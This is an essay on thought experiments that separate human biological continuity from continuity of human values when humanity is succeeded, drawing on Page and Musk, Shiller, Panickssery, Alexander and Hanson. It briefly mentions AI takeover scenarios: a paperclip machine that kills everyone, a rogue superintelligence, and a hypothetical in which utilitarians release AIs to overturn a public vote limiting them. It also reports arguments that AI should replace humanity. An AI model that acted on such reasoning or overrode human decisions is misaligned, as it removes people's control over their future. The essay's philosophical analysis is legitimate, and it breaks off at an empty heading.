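# Thought experiments that separate biological continuity from value continuity when humanity is succeeded

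## The two continuities and how a test case separates them

Succession is the passing of humanity's place in the world to other beings or to later humans, peacefully or by force. The successors might be artificial intelligences, altered descendants, computer copies of human minds, beings from another planet or, most familiarly, the next generation. People may object to a particular succession for different reasons. Some object that there would be no more human beings. Others object that nobody would still care about the things human beings care about, such as friendship, fairness, music or knowledge. Still others object to something that usually accompanies both losses, such as killing. Philosophers, psychologists and bloggers have devised imaginary cases to find out which of these reasons explains a person's objection.

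The best-known quarrel on this subject is between Larry Page, co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* relays the account in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. At a birthday party, Musk argued that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans entirely, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe that ought not to go out. Page called him a "specist", someone who favours his own species without good reason, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Isaacson dates the exchange to 2013. The New York Times, which IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows, places it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015. Musk also gave 2015 when he testified against OpenAI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon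 Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

Neither Page nor Musk said exactly what would be lost. Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. If he meant good by human standards, he expected human values to survive without human bodies, but if he meant good by the machines' own standards, he was willing to lose both. He may not have wanted the bodies gone at all, since Benzinga's *Larry Page Disliked Elon Musk's Love For Humanity*, also relaying the Times, reports that he dreamed of humans merging with machines.

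Musk gave two objections. The first, about the flicker of consciousness, is an argument against a universe without experience, and conscious machines would answer it. The second, "pro-human", is an argument for humanity, though it could mean the species or the human way of living and caring. His later remarks separate the two. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system), as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took this as a step towards successionism, the view that the replacement of humanity by suitable AI would be acceptable or good. The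 philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected similar readings from the AI critic Gary Marcus and from Dean Ball of OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious and noted that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. One post is thin evidence of his settled view, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) had already concluded from a long interview that he would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If that is right, the objection that mattered to him was always the one about consciousness.

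### Two kinds of continuity

Biological continuity holds when the successors are living members of the human species or its descendants by ordinary reproduction. Value continuity holds when the successors both care about what humans now care about and act on it. A machine that could describe human values perfectly but pursued something else would not meet the second definition. Because humans disagree about values, value continuity comes in degrees, and calling it "kept" or "lost" is a simplification.

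Biological continuity and value continuity have never fully separated in human history. Parents pass on their genes and then raise their children, and only humans have ever carried human values. Values do change between centuries, sometimes a great deal, so history offers partial examples of humans surviving without their old values, but none of human values surviving without humans. Someone who has only seen the two together cannot tell from her own reactions which one she is attached to, just as a statistician cannot separate the effects of two variables that always rise and fall together. Thought experiments supply the missing cases, in which one continues without the other.

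| | Values kept | Values lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology kept** | Grandchildren who care about roughly what their grandparents cared about | Humans who live on but care about nothing that people now care about |
| **Biology lost** | AI that shares human values, with no humans left | A machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips |

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the paperclip machine, a stock figure in writing about AI risk. The machine is not conscious, makes no art, does no philosophy, and erases the records of human history because they consist of usable atoms. The essay also gives an optimistic story, in which AIs and cyborgs colonise the galaxy, remember their human forebears fondly, and make art that may be beyond human comprehension. That story is close to the cell with values kept and biology lost, but does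 not fully belong there, because the AIs' hopes differ from human ones and some humans may stay on Earth. The essay places the likely future somewhere between the two stories. Few real proposals will fit any cell exactly, because the cells are pure cases.

Uploads illustrate the difficulty. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that, if it works, preserves that person's memories, character and values. By the definitions, a world of uploads has lost biological continuity and kept value continuity, just like a world of well-meaning AI. Yet supporters of uploading hold that an upload continues a particular person, which a newly built AI does not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, plainly sees uploading as a way to survive. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humanity could either fade out after starting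 up digital intelligence or work out "a successful merge". It also quotes an interview in which he described uploading brains to the cloud and added, "I'd love that."

Gradual replacement crosses the grid in steps so small that no single one looks like replacement. Genetic engineering might produce a new kind of human over a generation or two, brain implants might follow, and eventually the last unmodified people might die. Biology is kept at the first step and lost by the last, with no clear point at which the loss happened. *Should The Future Be Human?* gives a reason to doubt that this path is stable. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of a grandmaster and a chess program could beat the program alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. If mergers of human and machine minds follow the same pattern, the human part will drop out and the path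 will end in the lower row, whatever people intended.

### Extinction with and without successors

The word "extinction" is ambiguous in the same way. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) separates terminal extinction, in which the species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If a paperclip machine killed everyone, that would be terminal but not final extinction, because the machine would be the successor. On the grid, terminal extinction covers the whole lower row. Final extinction is off the grid because there are no successors whose values could match or fail to match ours. Torres also describes normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness, and the paperclip machine would cause this too.

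These distinctions matter because some writers define "humanity" as *Homo sapiens* together with any successors that have the right properties. On that definition, the species could vanish without human extinction occurring. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people may both say they oppose extinction while one wants to preserve the species and the other would welcome its replacement. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on extinction and value, finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the word means. Neither terminal nor final extinction describes a future in which humans survive but care about nothing that we care about, although someone attached to human values might think it just as great a loss.

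### Changing one thing at a time

A test case separates the two continuities by comparing our judgments of two scenarios that differ in only one respect. Torres gives an unusually clean pair. The first world is ours. The second is identical, with people doing experiments, writing poems and sitting in bars, except that none of them is conscious. Anyone who values the second world less must value consciousness, because nothing else has changed.

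The grid allows the same exercise. Let V(b, v) stand for how good someone judges a future to be, where b is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they do not, and v is 1 if human values survive and 0 if they do not. Then

- V(1,1) − V(0,1) is the weight of biology when values survive;
- V(1,0) − V(0,0) is the weight of biology when values are lost;
- V(1,1) − V(1,0) is the weight of values when humans survive;
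- V(0,1) − V(0,0) is the weight of values when humans are gone.

Someone who objects only to the loss of human beings will give zero for the last two differences, and someone who objects only to the loss of what humans care about will give zero for the first two. Many people may not give zero for any of them. The weight of biology may also differ between the two columns, so it is unclear whether the two weights can simply be added.

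In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third is the greater loss. Torres reports that most people pick the first step, but Parfit thought the second was enormously worse because it forecloses the whole future. Even if Parfit is right, his comparison doesn't show that the survival of the species is what matters, because human values also lose their last carrier when the last human dies. Separating the two would require a fourth scenario, in which the war kills everyone and an AI that shares human values carries on.

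### What else differs between the cases

A confound is a difference between two cases, other than the difference being tested, that could explain why people judge them differently. Six confounds recur throughout the literature on succession.

Killing is the most obvious confound. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an advanced, conscious alien species, with hopes of its own, sending a fleet to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The essay suggests that even Page would probably side with the humans, because the aliens mean to violate people's rights to life, liberty and property, not because of species loyalty. It would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. Siding with the humans against the fleet is therefore no evidence that biology matters. Torres makes the general distinction between Going Extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering,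 and Being Extinct, the state that follows. A fair test of biological continuity needs a case in which humans disappear peacefully.

A succession can be peaceful without being consensual, since a population might dwindle quietly under arrangements that nobody chose. Most of the pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour an end to the species insist that it be voluntary, according to Truthdig, whereas an AI takeover could happen over everyone's protests. The obvious fix is to stipulate that everyone agrees, but a reader may then take the unanimous agreement as a sign that the successors must be rather good.

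Consciousness is harder to hold fixed because value continuity may depend on it. An AI without experience could behave as though it cared about justice, but whether it would actually care is disputed. Readers who picture an "AI that shares human values" as a machine without experience are therefore judging a different case from readers who picture a conscious one.

There is also lineage, the chain of causes by which successors come from us, whether by birth, upbringing, copying or construction. Biological descent always includes lineage, so a preference for human successors could really be a preference for successors who come from us. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes a current dispute over this point in Silicon Valley, between people who would let newly built AIs displace humanity and people who want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.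 In Torres's view, both sides accept the end of the human species.

An objection to the speed of replacement can be mistaken for an objection to replacement itself. The humanist described in Truthdig opposes any posthuman takeover "within the next few centuries or millennia" but grants that the species will disappear in the very long run anyway. A machine takeover in twenty years differs from natural evolution over a million years in both its pace and the successor it produces.

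The last confound is doubt that the stipulated facts are possible. Some people want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans; Torres thinks this would not last, because the posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless population that uses up resources. A reader who agrees will mark down a story of peaceful coexistence for the extinction she expects to come next. AI with human values meets the same suspicion. A low mark may mean "I don't believe you", and the verdict then concerns the reader's forecast more than her values. (Wording can also move verdicts while every fact stays the same, which is a separate problem.)

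### Who favours succession now

In September 2025 the New York Academy of Sciences hosted an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She describes AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They expect it to become morally superior, so they think it is wrong to align it with human values, and they would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy attended. Samuel concludes that this is not a fringe view, but we can't tell from a guest list how many of the guests' colleagues agree, and she expects the average person to find the group's answers repugnant.

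Truthdig quotes older statements from two computer scientists. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machines as "the children of our minds", and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, has called succession to AI inevitable. Effective accelerationism, a movement that Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up AI development, has a less clear position. Verdon has written that it has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate. In its newsletter, the movement has called human flourishing a core value but has also said that it "isn't human-centric".

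These people agree that human biology need not survive, but they disagree about what must survive in its place. Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium, described consciousness as a flame and humanity as one torch that carries it. By that standard, an AI with wholly alien values might be an acceptable successor if it had experiences worth having. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit lives on in them. That is a claim about lineage and perhaps about values. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that humanity should engineer its own extinction if artificial creatures could have better lives. His argument is based on welfare and requires neither biological nor value continuity. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists base the case against extinction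 not only on future welfare but also on the value of humanity's existence itself.

A milder view is common among AI builders in San Francisco, if the conversations reported in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) are typical. One engineer told Teslo that he could see no future except permanent rule by a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, and that this was still much better than everyone dying. In that future, humans survive and may keep their values, but they no longer decide anything.

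## AI successors that share human values, with no humans left

Suppose that AI systems come to care about friendship, fairness, music and knowledge as humans do, and act accordingly, but no humans remain. Someone who sees no loss in this future does not value the human species for its own sake. A sense of loss is harder to interpret, because it may come from valuing human beings as such or from something else in the description.

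In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander names the features of an AI that would change his verdict on humans being succeeded by it. In his optimistic story, the AIs resemble R2-D2 or Isaac Asimov's robots, squabble over politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. They live peacefully beside humans before leaving for the galaxy, and if humans die out, it may be because they preferred sexbots to real relationships. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip machine may split its work among many subroutines, but neither the machine nor its subroutines are conscious. He would call the real future "basically fine" or "catastrophic" depending on how closely it resembled each story.

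### Features that move the verdict

Alexander begins with consciousness, and says he would feel its permanent disappearance from the universe as a loss, maybe a total one. He hopes that any information processing advanced enough to outcompete humans produces experience, but he takes seriously the possibility that only a few kinds do. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and the AI systems he knew in 2024 had nothing like them. This is weak evidence against AI consciousness, since nobody knows whether the waves help produce experience or merely accompany it in brains.

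He would also accept AIs more readily if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of a single model, but those copies together might amount to a hive mind rather than a nation. This matters for value continuity because some human values need separate people. Friendship requires someone else to befriend and fairness requires parties with different interests, so a hive mind could know that humans valued both and never have occasion to practise them.

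Science is the safest pursuit on Alexander's list, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still need physics to build better machinery. Art may not be useful in this way. If people make art largely to show off to one another, an AI with a different kind of individuality may lack the urge, and Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove all of this. An AI that studied physics only to make paperclips would lack the interest people sometimes have in knowledge for its own sake.

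An AI could have all of these features and still not share human values. The alien invaders in Alexander's essay presumably have them all, yet they are coming to kill everyone. His list describes minds that would be worth having in the universe, but successors that shared human values would also have to care about the right things, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Critics of successionism use a parable to question such lists. A man who likes forests is asked why, and he mentions the greenness, the smell, the rustling and the insects. The questioner offers him plastic trees that beat real ones on every item. The man refuses, because his list didn't capture what he liked. Defenders of succession answer that plastic trees make a bad forest, and that the man might well prefer a forest with trees the size of redwoods, plenty of animals and no mosquitoes to the logged woods near his home.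 The parable gives good reason to distrust any short specification of human values, but it doesn't show that every replacement for humanity would be unacceptable.

### Taking out the killing

Even when every feature turns out as well as it can, Alexander still feels "a residual core of resistance", and he uses the alien fleet to work out what it is. If humanity could stop the invaders with a microbe or a computer virus, he would want to use it, and he doubts that "specieist" is the right word for that. He says it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

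A violent takeover adds billions of deaths to the thought experiment and lowers the reader's opinion of the successors. A comment in *unpicking extinction* makes the same point about enhanced humans who wipe out everyone else, since they would be our murderers and it is hard to think of a murderer as a worthy successor. Humans disapprove of mass murder, so successors who commit it have failed to share human values in at least one large respect. A violent takeover therefore cannot be an example of human values continuing without humans, even if the machines share other human values, such as the enjoyment of music.

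Simon Knutsson (2019) describes a starker case, Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Doing so would increase the future total of well-being, possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater sum of happiness minus suffering, so it implies that killing and replacing everyone would be right.

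Suppose, for illustration, that leaving humanity alone would lead to 150 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, a balance of 100, and that replacing it would lead to 220 and 100, a balance of 120. If those are the only options, a traditional utilitarian must kill everyone for the extra 20. A negative utilitarian, who aims only to minimise suffering, would refuse because replacement doubles the suffering. She would still favour killing everyone and replacing no one, and critics reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to require destroying the world in this way. Knutsson, who defends negative utilitarianism, argues that killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, whereas the prospect of extra happiness does not seem enough to justify killing anyone. He concludes that arguments about wiping everyone out are at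 least as persuasive against the traditional theory as against his own.

Suboptimal Earth has several faults as a test of attachment to biology. Everyone is killed, and the new beings may share no human values, because the description mentions only their well-being. They could be blissful brains in vats with no friends, for example. Knutsson also believes that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall when farmed and wild animals are counted, and a reader who agrees may welcome the end of life here for that reason alone. Another of his cases, Suboptimal Paradise, avoids this last problem. The world has become a paradise with no suffering, but someone can still increase total well-being by killing and replacing everyone. People who reject this replacement can't be objecting to the quality of the new lives, but they may well be objecting to the murders.

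In one variant without coercion, nearly everyone has become a utilitarian, someone invents a way to create happier beings, and people volunteer to be replaced by them. An outsider who still objects has to overrule the people whose lives are at stake, which seems harder to defend than objecting to a massacre.

### Successors as insurance

The successors are also innocent if something else ends humanity. In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed AI successors as a kind of insurance policy against catastrophes such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic. Émile Torres associated the proposal with "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Vilaça protested that he and Lavazza had never advocated extinction or replacement. They assume that extinction is imminent and irreversible, and claim only that it would then be better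 to consider silicon-based successors than to do nothing, since such successors could carry on some of what is valuable in human beings.

Almost anyone can accept that claim. Even a person who would trade every AI in the galaxy for one surviving human village can prefer AI successors to an empty planet, because neither option includes surviving humans. Her agreement shows that she places some value on the successors, but not how much more she values humans. The insurance case removes the killing, but it also leaves out the future with humans that a test of biological continuity needs for comparison.

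In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler objects that Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal may accept extinction too quickly, since the same effort could go into preventing it. The problem is worst when the threat is a rogue superintelligence, which might interfere with the successors, perhaps to get their computing resources. According to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors already in place might hold off the rogue system. But a network strong enough to do that could presumably have protected the humans too. They also suggest that the rogue AI might be a tolerable successor, which Erler thinks is unlikely. For example, an AI that gave everyone cancer to find a cure quickly would have begun as a tool, and there is little reason to expect a tool to have the qualities they want in a successor. He concedes that making no plans for the worst case may be irresponsible.

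Erler then asks how much it would be worth to have AI successors if humans did die out. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow successors that carry on people's beliefs, desires and memories without having any experiences. On some theories of personal identity, individual people could survive in that form, and on some theories of well-being they could go on acquiring knowledge and virtue. But Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker who plays superb chess and is aware of nothing. He also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing its own field with nobody there to notice, and he doubts that it would contain much value.

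The sleepwalker case is a good test because it removes experience while keeping skill and knowledge fixed. Erler only guesses how many people would decline, but his reaction agrees with Alexander's. If they are right, successors without experience would be poor heirs even if they acted on every human value, so the insurance has to provide conscious successors.

### Humans who choose to have no children

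Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives the fullest account of a peaceful succession that people bring about on purpose. Shiller assumes people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way. These minds could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate the beauty of a theorem. He also assumes their makers could leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice. Land, energy and materials are finite, so resources that support a human life could support a better artificial one.

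The moral premise of Shiller's argument is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist. He defends this by appealing to a duty not to harm that most people already accept. It would be wrong to enrich ourselves now by wrecking the climate for future generations, even if those generations would exist only because of our decision. He finds no good reason to accept this duty and reject the duty to benefit.

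He concludes from this that humanity should arrange its own extinction, though without force or suicide. Artificial children would replace biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would not have to be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after our deaths.

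Shiller would not bar anyone from having natural children, and if even a few thousand people did, there would still be humans. Humans would disappear without force only if everyone eventually chose not to reproduce, and people who all made that choice would probably already care less than we do about the survival of their kind. In that case, their values would have changed before humans disappeared. To keep human values fixed, we have to imagine a sadder case than Shiller's, in which people want descendants as much as we do but give them up for the successors' sake.

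He considers several objections that would apply even if no force were involved. He replies that if human imperfections make life deeper, engineers can build imperfect creatures. If diversity matters, artificial creatures could vary more than humans do, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities, though this again departs from the case where no humans are left. He admits that nobody can manufacture naturalness, but he calls it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. He compares any remaining attachment to the species to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. These replies work against someone who values humans for their qualities, because a designer can add any quality the objector names, but they are much weaker against someone who values humans because they are her own kind.

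### The family case

Nina Panickssery, a frequent critic of successionism, takes this last position. She grants that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits. She would certainly not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether and expect people to be happy about being replaced.

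She defends partiality. She doesn't think other people should prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most of them to want descendants of their own, and she hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a good successor, so she doesn't object to building one as insurance. She would also accept very gradual change that each generation endorsed.

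However, killing and sterilising are uses of force, so her example has the same fault as the alien fleet. A cleaner version harms nobody. In one future, her nieces and nephews have children who inherit the family house. In the other, they happen to have no children, and kinder, happier strangers move in. Many people would still prefer the first future for their own families. Nobody's rights are at stake and the strangers are assumed to be better people, so the preference seems to come from attachment alone. Shiller counts arbitrary bias in favour of one's own group as a human vice, so he would design the successors without the feeling that Panickssery defends.

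It is less clear what Panickssery is attached to. Love of family is mostly love of particular people, and a peaceful succession wouldn't take any of them away. She extends the feeling to descendants who don't exist yet, and then to a species whose future members she will never meet. Someone might love his grandchildren and still feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time. Her critics also asked what made someone her "kind". If her grandchildren adopted a child with very different genes, the child would presumably count. If affection and a shared upbringing are enough, an AI that grew up among humans might count too, and her preference would then be for a certain lineage rather than for human biology.

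Another dispute concerns Panickssery's remark that biology had hardwired the preference into her. One critic replied that biology had also given him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. A person can have a drive without endorsing it. A defender of Panickssery answered that the wish to hurt opponents undermines our other aims, while some inherited preferences don't interfere with them. But a preference for humans can interfere with other aims if a world full of humans leaves no room for happy AIs. People who also care about happiness in general will then have to decide which they care about more.

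### The utilitarian answer

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an opinion essay hostile to total utilitarianism, applies the theory to AI successors. The theory counts every sentient being's well-being equally, whatever its species. If AIs could get more happiness than humans out of the same energy, and could exist in much greater numbers, total well-being would be greatest when the AIs had everything. Critics of utilitarianism had long cited such a being, which they called a "utility monster", as an objection. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and described a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

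The compromise costs a utilitarian almost nothing. Let a unit of resources produce 1 unit of well-being when humans use it and *k* units when AIs use it, and let humans keep a fraction *h* of all resources. Well-being per unit of resources is then

*h* + *k*(1 − *h*).

If *k* is greater than 1, the best value of *h* is zero, but raising it to 0.0001 lowers the total by less than 0.01%. With *k* at 100, however, humans would then supply only about one millionth of all well-being, and a strict utilitarian would give that up for any gain among the AIs that was even slightly larger. AI Frontiers similarly objects that utilitarians may sincerely hope to keep some humans around, but would almost certainly choose the AIs if they had to choose.

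In the essay's example of how such a choice might arise, the public votes to limit the power of AIs, utilitarians at an AI company see the vote as a ruinous loss of future well-being, and they release AIs that can overturn it. The essay offers weak evidence that this would happen. It relies partly on marriages and a shared house among people connected with Anthropic and the effective altruism movement, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse extinction. It also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than we are. The essay counts these people as utilitarians, but their reason might equally be a belief that AIs will have better values than we do, which has nothing to do with sums of pleasure.

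The utilitarian Peter Singer admires the physician Paul Farmer, who thought it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. But utilitarians can argue that children do better when parents favour their own. That would justify Panickssery's feelings as a useful habit, but not keeping humans once other beings could make better use of the planet, so it doesn't answer her objection.

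Some versions of utilitarianism favor humanity's continuation even if AI successors would share human values. If only the preferences of existing people count, humanity should continue, because most people alive now presumably want it to, and nobody wrongs a merely possible AI by not creating it. Opponents reply that the AIs, once they existed, would be as glad to exist as we are. The two sides disagree about whether possible beings have any claim on us, and stipulating what the AIs value can't settle that.

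An AI Frontiers essay recommends Eigenism, a theory in which each person weights the well-being of others by how closely connected they are to that person. Person *i* cares about the sum Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the well-being of *j* and *c*ᵢⱼ is the closeness of the connection. Total utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight. According to the essay, Eigenism doesn't recommend replacing humans, but that depends on how many AIs there are and how much weight each one gets. A trillion AIs with a weight of one millionth each would count for as much as a million equally happy people at full weight. AIs that had been trained on human writing and had worked alongside humans might have a much closer connection than that. If so, Eigenism could recommend replacement if there were enough AIs.

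### Whether an AI could share every human value

Panickssery's preference raises a difficulty for this case. Wanting one's own kind to continue is a common human value, and it refers to the person who holds it or to that person's group. It is not obvious that an AI could share such a value and still take our place.

Consider a grandmother, Rosa, who wants people to treat one another fairly and who wants her granddaughter Lena to live a long life and have children. Engineers build an AI to share Rosa's values. Fairness presents no difficulty, since Rosa and the AI can want exactly the same thing. The wish about Lena could turn into any of three wishes in the AI:

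- It might want Lena to live and have children. Then it wants what Rosa wants, and it will protect Lena's family instead of replacing it.
- It might want its own offspring to thrive, as Rosa wants hers to. Then it has a wish of the same form with a different object, and its family may compete with Rosa's.
- It might want young creatures in general to thrive. Then a world of happy young AIs would satisfy it completely, but Rosa would hardly agree that it shared her wish, because Lena has dropped out.

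An AI fully keeps Rosa's value only if it wants Lena herself to live, and that gives it a reason to keep humans alive. Likewise, if humans want humanity to continue, an AI that fully shared their values would want that too and would not remove them.

Several people who replied to Panickssery doubted that an AI with human values would replace humanity. One wrote that if AI killed and replaced everyone, the attempt to give it human values would presumably have failed, since most people don't want that outcome. Another argued that an AI with the right values would improve the existing world, including the humans in it, rather than replace its contents with ideal ones. On this view, humans belong in the future because they already exist, even if someone starting with an empty universe would have had no reason to create them.

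Other human aims also refer to humans, but less obviously. People want to work out physics and explore the universe themselves, and an AI that shared this wish would decline to do it for them. One person replying to Panickssery predicted that such an AI would stop people from dying, send probes to distant galaxies before they moved out of reach, and then leave the physics and exploration to humans.

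The conclusion that the AI "would not remove them" is slightly too strong. People want humanity to continue, but they want other things too, and few would give its survival infinite weight. An AI that fully shared their values would replace them only if the gain to everything else they care about outweighed the value they place on humanity's survival. In that case, the humans would agree with the choice if they understood it and stood by their own values. Much depends on whether the AI could judge this correctly. Alexander remarks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work that is needed before trusting it to decide humanity's fate.

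Panickssery was not reassured, because she saw no reason why doing the right thing should include her having descendants. Someone discussing her view added that most humans might decide, after long reflection, that having an unenhanced child was a form of child abuse. An AI that acted on that verdict would share the majority's values but frustrate hers. Self-referring wishes are especially hard to combine, since each person's wish is about different people.

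In some versions of the case, an AI could still share every human value, including Rosa's love for Lena. It could do so after a pandemic, because it didn't cause the deaths. It would have reason to mourn, since some of its wishes could no longer be satisfied. If humans instead lost their wish for descendants and chose to have no children, they could leave behind a similar AI without that reason to mourn. But if AIs displace people who would rather stay, and the gain is not one those people would accept on reflection, the AIs can share only the values that don't refer to us, such as caring about friendship, fairness, music and knowledge wherever they occur.

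Suppose Rosa thinks a future with no humans, only AI successors that share human values, is worse than one in which humans survive. Her verdict is hard to interpret. She may value the species for its own sake, or she may have noticed that the successors, who supposedly share her values, have no interest in Lena, whom she cares about. Stipulating that human values continue was supposed to rule out the second explanation, but it does so only for people who have no wishes about their own kind.

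## Surviving humans with alien values

In the reverse case, Rosa gets what she wants for Lena but almost nothing else. Lena has children, they have children, and a thousand years from now humans still live all over the Earth. But these humans have no friends and want none. They find the idea of fairness silly, make no music and are curious about nothing. The species has survived without its values. If Rosa judges this future no better than one full of machines with alien values, she gives the species no weight of its own once its values have gone.

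Much of the discussion of this case goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in spring 2023 that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. He wrote that most people are vaguely optimistic about distant times until somebody describes one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it is science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder because people could now talk to a piece of the future. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Hanson doesn't think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

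### Unaligned descendants

Hanson's argument has three premises:

1. Humans are culturally plastic. Anthropologists have shown in great detail how much people's values depend on the culture they grow up in.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Past trends and the best theories suggest that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

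If all three are true, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI. Hanson calls them "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems that don't pursue the goals people intended. If the change comes soon enough, these descendants will live alongside people born today, come into conflict with them and have more power.

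If culture changed at fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries bring now. A woman who was thirty when the speed-up began would, at eighty, have lived through 2,500 years' worth of change. She would be further from the world of her youth than we are from Plato's, since culture changed more slowly than it does now for most of the time since Plato.

The first two premises have decent support. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three debates about them between Hanson and his critics. Hanson points to changes in attitudes to gender, family, work and religion, and to foragers who took on farmers' values when they became farmers. Wealth has since let people drift partway back, so they accept hierarchy at work but live more like foragers at home.

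Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who disagrees with Hanson about AI, also thinks that changes in values have mostly followed changes in technology and the economy. He guessed that without those technological and economic changes, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did. Someone replied that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel granted that such differences matter and can last a very long time, so technology explains a good deal of cultural change but not all of it.

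The third premise is much shakier. Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a fiftyfold rise in the growth rate would make it double about every four months. His conclusion holds without AI only if the economy can grow that fast without AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson he found it hard to imagine a civilisation whose technology kept advancing without producing ever more intelligent computers. If Aaronson is right, a world that avoided AI would probably grow more slowly, and humans with alien values would not appear until a much later century.

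Hanson compares his default future with the AI takeover that most worried his Twitter followers, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and, with greatly changed values, kills everyone. He finds three main differences:

- The new AI comes from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. Hanson, who regards AIs as descendants too in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), asks whether this can really matter so much.
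- The takeover happens much faster, and in his view implausibly fast.
- One AI takes over, where in the default future a whole world changes. A single AI is less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans.

One reader objected that the death of all humans deserved a place on this list. Hanson touches on this when he says that in the default future older people might retire to some margin and live off their investments, though he thinks this hope is far from assured if a decade brings a thousand years' worth of cultural change. The descendants in his scenario might dispossess or kill their elders, and the species would still survive. It would be unfair to compare a massacre by the AI with a comfortable retirement among the strange humans, so the people already alive must be spared in both futures or in neither.

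### Two reasons to fear the machines more

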